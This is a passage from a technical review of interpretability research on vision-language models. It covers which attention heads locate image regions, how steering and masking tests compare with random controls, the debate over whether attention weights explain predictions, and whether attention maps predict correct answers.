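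Gandikota and Bau could also change the target every 50 tokens while the model wrote. The model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3, but described whichever panel the heads were steered to. On ordinary photographs, they steered the same heads to the box around an object and asked what the main object there was. The model named the object in 76.5 percent of cases, compared with 25.9 percent for random heads. They left out most small objects, whose boxes cover only a handful of patches.

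The 83.1 percent is the best of several results. With four other wordings of the question, accuracy was as low as 64.7 percent. The random heads came from layers 20 to 35. When Gandikota and Bau drew them instead from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, accuracy with random heads rose to 38.6 percent. That is still far below 83.1 percent, but the size of the gap depends on which heads serve as the control.

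Results also varied between models. For each model, the table uses the number of heads that worked best:

| Model | Heads steered | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
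| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form only when the image encoder is trained together with the language model, because the two LLaVA models and Bunny keep the encoder frozen, while Ovis fine-tunes the same kind of encoder that Bunny freezes. They present this as a hypothesis, since the models also differ in resolution and language model. The test may also put LLaVA at a disadvantage, because they had to squash the wide strips into a square, which left each panel only four patches wide in LLaVA-1.5. Localization heads work well in LLaVA-1.5, so its attention can follow a phrase even where steering has little effect.

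### Visual retrieval heads

A model might respond to steering through heads that it doesn't normally need. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested need directly by switching heads off. They asked VLMs to write the coordinates of a box around the object a phrase describes. For each head, they measured how much weight the tokens of the written answer put on patches inside the correct box, and averaged this over 200 images. They called the top 20 heads visual retrieval heads, set their output to zero, and counted how many boxes on RefCOCO were still correct:

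| Percent of boxes correct | All heads | 20 random heads off | Top 5 off | Top 10 off | Top 20 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 |

Twenty heads make up 1.7 to 2.6 percent of the attention heads in these models. The models still wrote properly formatted boxes, but put them in the wrong places. Seven other models gave similar results.

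The heads also matter for tasks other than writing boxes. In Qwen3-VL-8B, switching off the same 20 heads lowered accuracy from 78.2 to 36.9 percent on questions about single objects in synthetic scenes, and from 88.4 to 74.5 percent on counting. Switching off random heads changed these scores by less than two points.

Park and colleagues also found that the heads carry over between VLMs built on the same language model, even when the image encoders differ. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B drops from 85.8 to 5.8 percent when they switch off the heads they found in Magma-8B, which is also based on Llama 3. So a model from the LLaVA family, where gaze steering worked poorly, can still depend heavily on a few heads to find objects. These heads probably get their role partly from the language model, since that is the main thing the two VLMs share.

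A high retrieval score doesn't reliably show how important a head is. In Qwen2.5-VL, switching off the top five heads barely mattered, but switching off the next five nearly destroyed the ability. Switching off five heads chosen by the attention of the question's tokens instead did more damage, lowering accuracy to 56.1 percent. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any information it carries from the text, so the drop may not come entirely from lost access to the image.

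In example pictures from Park and colleagues, even attention averaged over all heads falls on the right object, so averaging fails only in some settings. The averaged maps from Qwen3.5 that did poorly came from the tokens of a caption phrase.

### What the choice of score changes

The three studies read attention from different tokens and test the heads in different ways:

| | Tokens whose attention is read | Test | Random control |
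|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Last token of the phrase | Draw boxes from the maps | None |
| Gandikota and Bau | Last token of the prompt | Steer 100 heads | 100 heads from layers 20 to 35 |
| Park and colleagues | Tokens of the written answer | Switch off 20 heads | 20 heads |

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied these choices one at a time in Qwen3-VL-8B. Their questions either gave a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). They read attention from the last prompt token, the question's own words, or the generated answer, and used strips of either comics or photographs. Each of the 12 combinations gives a list of 100 heads, and one of these lists reproduces the gaze heads exactly.

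They first compared the lists with one another. The numbers are medians:

| What differs between two lists | Heads in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the random half of the data | 96 to 99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 |
| Type of question | 55 |
| Tokens whose attention is read | 49 |

Each recipe for selecting heads is very stable, but changing the recipe changes which heads are selected. Reading attention from a different token replaces about half of the selected heads, while changing the images replaces about a sixth. Researchers who claim to have found "the" heads that connect words to regions should therefore report which token they read attention from.

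### Steering against random heads

Kadir and Sonntag then steered all 12 sets. Their test image was a grid of four photographs, and the model chose among four lettered answers. They steered each set of heads once to the photograph with the correct answer and once to another photograph. The score is the probability of the correct letter in the first case minus its probability in the second. It is 0 if the direction of steering makes no difference and 1 if it decides the answer completely. Computing the score doesn't require another model to judge the text.

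Each discovered set was compared with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. No discovered set stood out, since even the best-placed one had 2 random sets that steered at least as well. The gaze heads scored −0.003, and 8 of their 20 random sets did at least as well. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a discovered set with only one random set, as the earlier studies did, provides little evidence.

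The strength of the steering may be part of the reason. Adding a number s to a score multiplies the patch's weight by e^s before the weights are scaled to sum to 1 again. Take one head that has 30 percent of its weight on the image, spread evenly over six panels, and another that has only 0.6 percent there. The table gives the share of each head's total weight that lands on the chosen panel when the other five get −s:

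| Strength s | Head that attends to the image | Head that mostly ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 10 | >0.99 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both studies used a strength of 10,000, which makes any head, even one that normally attends only to text, put all its weight on the chosen region. The test therefore shows mainly what happens when 100 heads are forced to attend to one region, and the result hardly depends on which of them would have done so unforced. At a strength of 3, the heads that already attend to the image respond far more than the others.

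A small pilot by Kadir and Sonntag fits this calculation. At a strength of 3, the two sets found from the words of object-naming questions scored 0.87 and 0.79, each above all five of its random sets. The gaze heads scored 0.31, also above all five of theirs, but a similar set found on photographs did not beat its random sets. Five random sets are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that some discovered heads differ from random ones under gentle steering.

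The original comics measurement still holds. In Gandikota and Bau's own tests, random sets of heads of different sizes from layers 20 to 35 never steered more than 16 percent of answers in Qwen3-VL-8B, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 83.1 percent result. However, they did not match the random heads to the gaze heads layer by layer, and Kadir and Sonntag did not use comics for their steering test. It is therefore still unknown whether well-matched random heads could steer descriptions of comics. On 11 other tasks with grids of images, the top 20 gaze heads scored 0.139 and a layer-matched random set scored 0.102. The gap is small but statistically clear, although it again comes from a single random set.

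### Which heads the model needs

Masking separated the sets much better. Kadir and Sonntag blocked each set's attention to the image, leaving its attention to text alone, while the model answered a multiple-choice question about a photograph. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, and subtracted the fall for an unrelated photograph. In a second test they used a grid of four photographs and hid only one of them from the heads. The score is how much more it hurt to hide the photograph with the answer than to hide another. The highest possible score there is 0.716. Each cell gives the result for heads found on comics, then for heads found on photographs:

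| Question and tokens used to find the heads | One photograph | Grid of four |
|---|---|---|
| Position, last token (the gaze heads' recipe) | −0.009, −0.002 | 0.004, 0.001 |
| Position, question's words | 0.043, 0.036 | 0.194, 0.222 |
| Object, last token | 0.002, −0.002 | 0.005, 0.007 |
| Object, generated answer | 0.030, 0.010 | 0.247, 0.181 |
| Object, question's words | 0.116, 0.126 | 0.381, 0.333 |

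Heads identified from the question's words were the most necessary, and heads identified from the last token hardly mattered. On the single photograph, the two sets in the bottom row scored higher than all 250 of their random sets. The damage from disabling any 100 heads doesn't explain this alone, since sets chosen to be disruptive, including 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025. Heavy attention to the image doesn't explain it either, because the 100 heads with the most image attention scored −0.002.

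How much the model depends on these heads varies between tests. Blocking the comics set from the bottom row lowered the probability of the correct answer on a single photograph from 0.995 to 0.885, so the model usually still answered correctly. The other heads evidently supply enough information for it to recognize one large object. The effects in Park and colleagues' test were much larger, perhaps partly because writing a box requires an exact location and partly because their intervention was stronger, removing everything a head does.

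The difference in task may also explain why the studies favor different tokens. Park and colleagues identified important heads more consistently from the tokens of the written answer than from the question's tokens. Their models write coordinates, so the models may still be reading positions from the image as they write. For a multiple-choice question, the model can compare each option with the image as it processes that option. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked the photograph-derived set from the bottom row, the score was 0.140 if they blocked it only at the question and its options, and 0.000 if they blocked it only at the last token.

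Other models also depend on heads found from the question's words. The object-naming set scored 0.054 on Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 on Qwen2-VL-7B, above all 20 random sets. On five further models, the object-naming and answer-token sets beat their random controls on benchmarks unrelated to the discovery data, but each was compared with only one random set.

### Finding a region and reading it

The disagreement about tokens makes more sense if finding the right region and reading it are separate steps. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B, using strips of panels that each contain a shape and a letter, and questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. Suppose the first run's question is about a star in panel 4, and the second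 run has a different image and a question about a heart in panel 2. If copying values from the first run makes the second run output the letter in panel 4 of its own image, the values must have carried a location. If the second run outputs the letter from the first image, they carried the answer.

Gandikota and colleagues found the following steps:

1. At the word for the shape, 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word to the right panel. They call these binding heads. Copying the output of these heads made the second run answer from the copied location in 85.9 percent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 percent for random heads from the same layers.
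2. Another 16 heads, the relay heads, carry the location to the last token of the prompt, a colon. Blocking them from the text left the original answer in place in only 7.8 percent of cases.
3. Gaze heads follow the location to the panel and bring back what it shows. Later layers turn this into a word.

The published gaze heads thus belong to the reading step, after other heads have already settled where to read. This can explain why the last token and the question's words pick out different heads, and why blocking the image at the question's words did more damage in Kadir and Sonntag's test. The match isn't exact, since the two studies used different tasks and Gandikota and colleagues chose heads by their causal effect. They report that heads chosen this way read the location better than heads chosen by attention. (WISH, too, chooses its heads by their estimated effect on a word.)

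Because there are two steps, a bright panel in a binding head's map is evidence that the model has matched the word to a place, but not that it has retrieved what is there. The head can attend to the right panel at the word "star" without retrieving the letter in it. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiment, giving these heads the value vectors of a different image while keeping the original queries and keys left the answer unchanged in 95.4 percent of cases.

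### What the heads do outside the test

Comics, lettered panels and box-drawing prompts are narrow tasks, and a name like "gaze head" describes only what a head did on them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at Anthropic for examining attention heads in language models. The tool shows the passages in a dataset on which a chosen head is most active, along with the head's attention patterns. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that the tool covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia. Examining a head over varied text can reveal uses that a single task would miss.

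Binding heads match the question's words to a panel. When a question has several answers, they also link each answer the model has written to the panel it came from, which helps the model keep its place in the list. Kadir and Sonntag tested one of their two most necessary sets of heads on questions that the text alone could answer. Blocking these heads from the image had no effect, but blocking them from the text lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.65. Blocking a random set of 200 heads lowered it by 0.72, so the tested heads may be no more important than others for processing text.

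## Whether attention weights explain an answer

Switching off attention heads shows which parts of a model are necessary for an answer, but people who look at a heatmap usually want to know which part of the image the answer came from. Researchers first argued in 2019 about whether attention weights can show this, and their evidence came from text.

### Two premises about weights and predictions

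In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text and give a short answer, such as whether a film review is positive. The network reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can hold information from the whole text. A single attention step then takes a weighted sum of the vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. One heatmap over the words therefore shows all the model's attention weights.

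Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

For the first premise, they used two other measures. One is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with a word. The other is the change in the output when the word is left out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Where the table gives a range, it covers the averages for the different classes of answer:

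| Agreement with attention weights (τ) | Gradient | Leaving words out | Gradient, encoder without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hospital notes, acute or chronic anemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
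| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 68 percent of word pairs, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on 50 percent. Agreement was much higher in the last column, which comes from a simpler network that processes each word alone. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information from different words. Its attention weights apply to vectors that hold information from many words, but the heatmap shows each weight on one word.

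The other two measures, gradients and the effect of leaving out words, agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, except on the sentence pairs. Jain and Wallace don't treat either measure as ground truth, and they note that long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. Attention may still agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

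For the second premise, they kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the median change in the output was often small, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original while moving the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights a and b with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

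JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m), where m = (a + b) / 2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 (ln 2) when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights were largest on "waste" and the alternative ones on "was", and the model predicted 0.01 with both. Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

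One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When a note showed that the patient had the disease, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested more directly whether attention weights rank inputs by importance by erasing inputs in order of weight. If the ranking holds, erasing the inputs with the highest weights should change the prediction sooner than erasing others. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the dispute, Serrano and Smith found that the weights often fail to identify the vectors that matter most to the prediction.

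### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second premise, that different weights should give a different prediction.

They first point out that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and the other layers learned alongside it, so a researcher can't treat the weights as free numbers. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they never produced a model that would assign those weights. The search also has a lot of freedom, because a film review averages 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to keep the same.

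Their other objection is that people use attention as *an* explanation, which does not have to be the only one. The first set of weights isn't shown to be wrong just because a second set would have led to the same prediction. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "waste", a model that reads only one of them can still reach the right verdict, and a heatmap marking that word would be accurate.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on the classification tasks:

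- They trained the same network with equal weights on all words. On two news tasks it did almost as well as with learned weights (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942), so they dropped those tasks. If a model doesn't need attention, its weights can't settle the dispute.
- They trained the network with eight different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short review sentences they varied little. On diabetes notes without the disease they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.
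- They trained a whole model, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the original with weights as different as possible. Its loss is the difference between the predictions minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the weights, so a larger λ pushes the weights further apart.
- They gave different sets of weights to a small network that sees each word alone. If a set of weights really marks the important words, it should help this network too.

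The table combines these results, with λ at 0.001 for the adversary. All rows except the third are F1 scores:

| | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| JSD between their weights | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
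| With the original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| With the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The upper half of the table supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On film reviews, one consistent model reached the same score with weights almost as far from the original ones as possible. The score fell clearly only on diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make people cautious about reading attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, but they also show that searching text by text exaggerates how easy the weights are to change.

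In the lower half, the original weights helped the word-by-word network on every task, while the adversary's weights made it much worse on both kinds of review. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But weights can help a second network without showing what the first one relied on, so the result supports attention as a plausible explanation more than as a faithful one.

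### What carries over to images

*The elephant in the interpretability room* points out that the dispute mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism. A VLM has more than a thousand attention heads and usually generates its answer as text, so some of the dispute's premises apply to it better than others.

The mixing problem applies fully to images, because an image encoder moves content between patches before any word attends to them, much as the recurrent network mixed the words. Comparing the weights with other measures of importance therefore makes as much sense for images as for text, and we have the same reasons to expect poor agreement.

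A recurrent classifier can do without learned attention weights because its word vectors already contain the context. A VLM needs attention because the text can get information from the image only through it. If every link between them were blocked, the model would have to answer from the question alone. This does not mean that any particular attention map shows where the answer came from.

The argument from alternative weights applies only partly to VLMs. Many sets of weights can still give a head the same output. But Jain and Wallace could change the weights and keep everything else fixed because only the output layer came afterward. In a VLM, changing the weights in layer 10 changes the queries and keys in layer 11, so the weights can be changed in isolation only in the last layer. The task may also matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*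 (2022) reports that training an adversary didn't produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Answering a question about an image is more like those tasks than like classifying a review as positive or negative.

The opposite problem, in which a model relies on inputs to which it gives little weight, also carries over. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a way to train a model to put little weight on chosen words while still depending on them. This is possible because other vectors can carry the same content. It can happen in a VLM without such training, because neighboring patches can hold part of an object's information.

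Erasing inputs is the approach that transfers best, and most tests on VLMs now use some version of it.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is necessary if hiding it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when shown only that region. If a photograph contains two dogs and the question is whether there is a dog, each dog is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the answer changes only when both are hidden.

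A deletion test hides the part of the image that a map ranks highest and checks whether the answer changes, which measures whether that part was necessary. Better tests also hide a random part of the same size and compare how often the answer changes, because painting over any part of an image can disturb a model. The amount hidden also matters. If the question is about a dog that fills a third of the image and the test hides only an eighth, enough of the dog may remain visible for the model to answer, even if the map is perfect.

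A deletion test also checks only whether the marked region matters to the answer, not whether attention carried information from that region. A map from a separate object detector could pass the test if the model needs to see the object to answer. Testing the weights themselves requires blocking attention links, as the experiments on heads did.

### Attention against maps made by questioning the model

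*AnswerMap* (September 2026) reports the least favorable results for attention. It makes a map without looking inside the model. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in the strip. It then records the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The value of each cell is the probability for its row times the probability for its column.

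With two strips in each direction, suppose the top half gets 0.9 and the bottom half 0.1, while the left half gets 0.8 and the right half 0.2. Multiplying these gives 0.72 for the top left cell, 0.18 for the top right, 0.08 for the bottom left and 0.02 for the bottom right. The method needs only 16 questions for 64 cells, but it can fail when the object appears in more than one place. If one dog is at the top left and another at the bottom right, all four strips get a high probability, so the two empty corners also get high scores.

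These scores measure sufficiency, because the model sees each strip without the rest of the image. Occlusion, the usual alternative, measures necessity by hiding one cell at a time and recording how much the answer changes.

The AnswerMap researchers compared the maps in two ways. In the agreement test, the model points at the thing a phrase describes, and the score (AUC) is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. Chance is 0.5. In the deletion test, they hid the top 8 cells of 64 and counted how many correct answers changed. TextVQA asks about text in images, and GQA asks about objects and relations. The model is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL:

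| Map | AUC at the model's own point | TextVQA answers changed, percent | GQA answers changed, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 strips | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, selected layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
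| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

A version of AnswerMap that combines grids of three and five strips reached an AUC of 0.853. Blurring the hidden cells instead of filling them with gray changed the TextVQA results by at most about one point.

The AUC of 0.38 makes attention look worse than it should. The researchers tried all 36 layers on 200 examples and used the one they considered best, but that layer scored lower than the last layer on all three collections of phrases in the agreement test, so they must have chosen it by some other measure. The last layer's AUC of 0.464 is fairer, though still slightly below chance.

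The researchers attribute the results to attention sinks, which probably do explain much of the deletion result, since a few sink patches can take up several of the eight cells. But sinks can't explain an AUC of 0.38, because AUC depends only on ranks. If 10 of 500 patches are sinks, they can lower the AUC by at most 0.02. For the AUC to be this low, the correct region must also rank below many ordinary patches. One possible cause is the preference for corners and borders that Berger and colleagues measured, since people mostly ask about things nearer the center.

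In the deletion test on TextVQA, hiding the cells with the highest attention weights changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random cells. On GQA, attention did no better than random. The claim in *AnswerMap* that attention fails both tests is therefore too strong for TextVQA, although attention did far worse than the other methods there.

The agreement test is also a weak test of explanation. Pointing at an object and saying whether it is in a strip are closely related tasks, so AnswerMap has an advantage. Unlike the deletion test, the agreement test relies on where the model points, which is another output and need not show what the model used to answer.

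The results also depend on the model. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, attention reached an AUC of 0.634, compared with 0.823 for AnswerMap. That is clearly above chance, whereas attention scored below chance in a model from the same family half that size. The deletion tests on the larger models covered only AnswerMap, occlusion and random regions, so they don't show whether the better attention map would also have done better in those tests.

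### Tests that attention passes

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, report a much better result. They added a small module to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Whenever the model writes down something that it needs to check in the image, the module attends to the patches and returns 32 vectors that the model uses in its next step. They then hid the regions with the highest attention and tested the model on V\*, the set of questions about small details in large photographs:

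| | Accuracy on V\*, percent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.8 | |
| Random regions hidden | 77.7 | −6.1 |
| Most attended regions hidden | 36.5 | −47.3 |

*AnswerMap* counts changes among correct answers. For comparison, 47.3 points is a net loss of 56 percent of the correct answers, and 6.1 points is a loss of 7 percent. That is close to AnswerMap's result on TextVQA and about three times the result for attention there.

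But unlike a VLM's ordinary attention, the module got a reward during training when the answer was correct and its attention also resembled a map from a separate, strong vision-language model, so it should produce a good map. The reward added only 1.2 points of accuracy on V\*, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test how much it improved the map. They also didn't hide the regions that the original model attends to, so the experiment can't show whether the module explains answers better than ordinary attention. It does show that attention can pass a deletion test by a wide margin when training pushes it toward the relevant region.

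In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) used the language model's own attention weights. For each word of an answer about a chart, their method combines the weights on the image across all heads and layers and projects them back onto the image. They report that a deletion test supports the maps as faithful. Charts may be a favorable case because much of a chart is blank and the answer is often in one bar or label.

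Speech models are a useful comparison because many have a separate cross-attention layer between the encoded sound and the text. Researchers hid random parts of a recording 20,000 times, measured the effect on each word, and compared the resulting maps with the models' cross-attention weights. In a model that transcribes English, the best single head reached a correlation of 0.52, and most heads scored much lower. Averaging the heads of the last layer gave a correlation of 0.59. Across several models, languages and tasks, the correlation after averaging over heads and layers was between 0.49 and 0.63.

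When the researchers hid parts of the encoder's output instead of the sound, the correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. The mixing of sounds inside the encoder therefore accounts for some of the disagreement, but much of it remains even where attention operates. The researchers describe these numbers as the share of relevance that attention captures, about half. That is probably generous, because a correlation isn't a share, and correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 correspond to 24 to 40 percent of the variance.

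### Why the results differ

How researchers combine the weights seems to matter a lot. The AnswerMap researchers took one layer at a time or used rollout. Hutchinson and colleagues combined all heads and layers, and in speech models averaging nearly always helped. Wahba and colleagues also summed attention over all layers, and their raw attention maps did better in deletion tests than gradient-weighted relevance in five of six models. The AnswerMap researchers found that gradient-weighted relevance did better than raw attention, by a factor of two on TextVQA. The two studies also differ in models and questions, but a sum over layers can include layers that attend to the right region, which a single layer may miss.

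Adding more heads can't be the whole explanation, because most of the useful attention may come from a few heads. In example pictures from Park and colleagues, the averaged attention still fell on the right object when they kept only their 20 visual retrieval heads, and mostly did not when they left those heads out. Averaging probably works when the useful heads are strong enough to show through the others, which would vary by model. This may partly explain the difference between the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

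The type of question also limits how well any map can do. For AnswerMap, the share of changed answers was 53.4 percent on TextVQA and 22.4 percent on GQA. For occlusion, it was 48.8 and 18.2 percent. An answer on TextVQA is usually a piece of text in one place, while a GQA question about a kitchen may have clues all over the picture. V\* is more like TextVQA, because its questions concern one small object. A score from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how attention would do on another, and it is more informative to compare attention with other maps on the same questions.

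Redundancy affects even a perfect map. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary of *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), how faithful attention is varies from one input to the next, and often no attended region is necessary on its own.

Other evidence also suggests that images contain more than a model needs. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens lowered scores only slightly on a widely used test of whether models invent objects. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found that hiding 30 percent of the patches, chosen by rank, lowered the scores of three VLMs by only 8.2 to 11.3 points.

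Redundancy makes a failed deletion test hard to interpret. In the photograph with two dogs, suppose a map puts 0.6 of its weight on the left dog, 0.3 on the right dog and 0.1 on the grass. Hiding only the left dog leaves the answer unchanged, as hiding the grass would. The map therefore looks no better than a random one, although it gives most of its weight to the two things that the answer can come from. Hiding both dogs, or showing the model each region alone, would distinguish the dogs from the grass. Testing every combination takes too many runs, because 64 cells have 2,016 pairs and over four billion groups of eight. According to Wahba and colleagues, EAGLE, which hides and reveals parts of the image, avoids this by searching greedily for regions that are sufficient or necessary.

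The 2019 dispute takes a different form here. Jain and Wallace thought that when several explanations are plausible, a model should highlight all of them, though they accepted that one sufficient explanation may satisfy others. A map that marks only the left dog is incomplete by their standard, but by Wiegreffe and Pinter's it may be a good explanation, provided the model did use the left dog. A deletion test can't decide between the two standards, because hiding the left dog doesn't change the answer either way.

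A region can also be necessary for an answer without showing what the answer names. In the AnswerMap experiments, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was asked whether particular objects were in an image, and it wrongly said "yes" 223 times. Hiding the top region of AnswerMap's map reversed 69.5 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 11.2 percent for a random region. The model depended on something in the top region even though the object wasn't in the image.

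## Whether looking at the right region means a right answer

When someone asks a VLM what color a traffic light is and the attention map peaks on the light, the map is evidence that the model attended to the light, at least in the heads and layers the map covers. It is a reason to trust the answer only if answers with such maps are correct more often than answers without them.

Wrong answers with good maps don't settle that further claim. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the map marks the right region for 15 percent of the 300 wrong answers. The value of a good map then depends on how many right answers also have one:

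| Right answers with a good map | Accuracy when the map is good | Accuracy when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| 60 percent | 90 percent | 52 percent |

In the top row, a user learns nothing about the answer from the map. In the bottom row, the map is useful, although the same 45 wrong answers have a good map.

### Sharp maps and correct answers

In a study called the VLM Reliability Probe, Mann and colleagues tested the belief that a sharp attention map means a trustworthy answer. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 3,090 items. Of these, 1,000 were yes-or-no questions from POPE about whether an object is present, 2,000 concerned counting and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended. For each layer, they averaged the weights over all heads and all answer tokens, renormalized them over the image, and described the map's shape with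 two numbers:

- Spatial entropy, here −Σ p log p over single patches, is low when a few patches hold most of the weight.
- The group count keeps the patches that make up the top 30 percent of the attention and counts the separate groups they form, minus one. A single bright spot scores 0.

The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the group count and −0.012 for entropy. The 95 percent confidence intervals were within 0.05 of zero, so any linear relationship is probably tiny.

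They then measured how well several signals rank correct answers above wrong ones on POPE, using AUROC (the same measure as AnswerMap's AUC, so chance is 0.5). The hidden-state probe in the table is a small classifier, trained on labeled examples, that uses the model's internal vector at one layer to predict whether the answer is right.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
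| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Because the probe learned from labels and the two shape measures did not, Mann and colleagues also trained a network on the attention maps of all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, which reached 0.725. Attention therefore carries some information about correctness that entropy and group counts don't capture, though much less than the best hidden layer. The choice of hidden layer matters a great deal, since a linear probe on the final hidden state reached only 0.620.

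Probes also did worse outside POPE. On VQAv2, PaliGemma's probe scored 0.795, while the model's own answer probability scored 0.892. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.745 for LLaVA-1.5's probe on the same benchmark. It comes from the same group, uses the same models and items, and reports the same correlations, so it is not independent confirmation.

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) provides separate support for probing. Its probes predicted hallucinations (content that the image doesn't support) before the model generated any text, with an AUROC of up to 0.93 across eight VLMs.

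### What a map's shape leaves out

Entropy and group counts don't depend on where attention falls. If the question is about a chair, a map concentrated on a lamp scores the same as one equally concentrated on the chair. The near-zero correlations therefore concern sharpness and don't directly test whether attention to the right object predicts a right answer.

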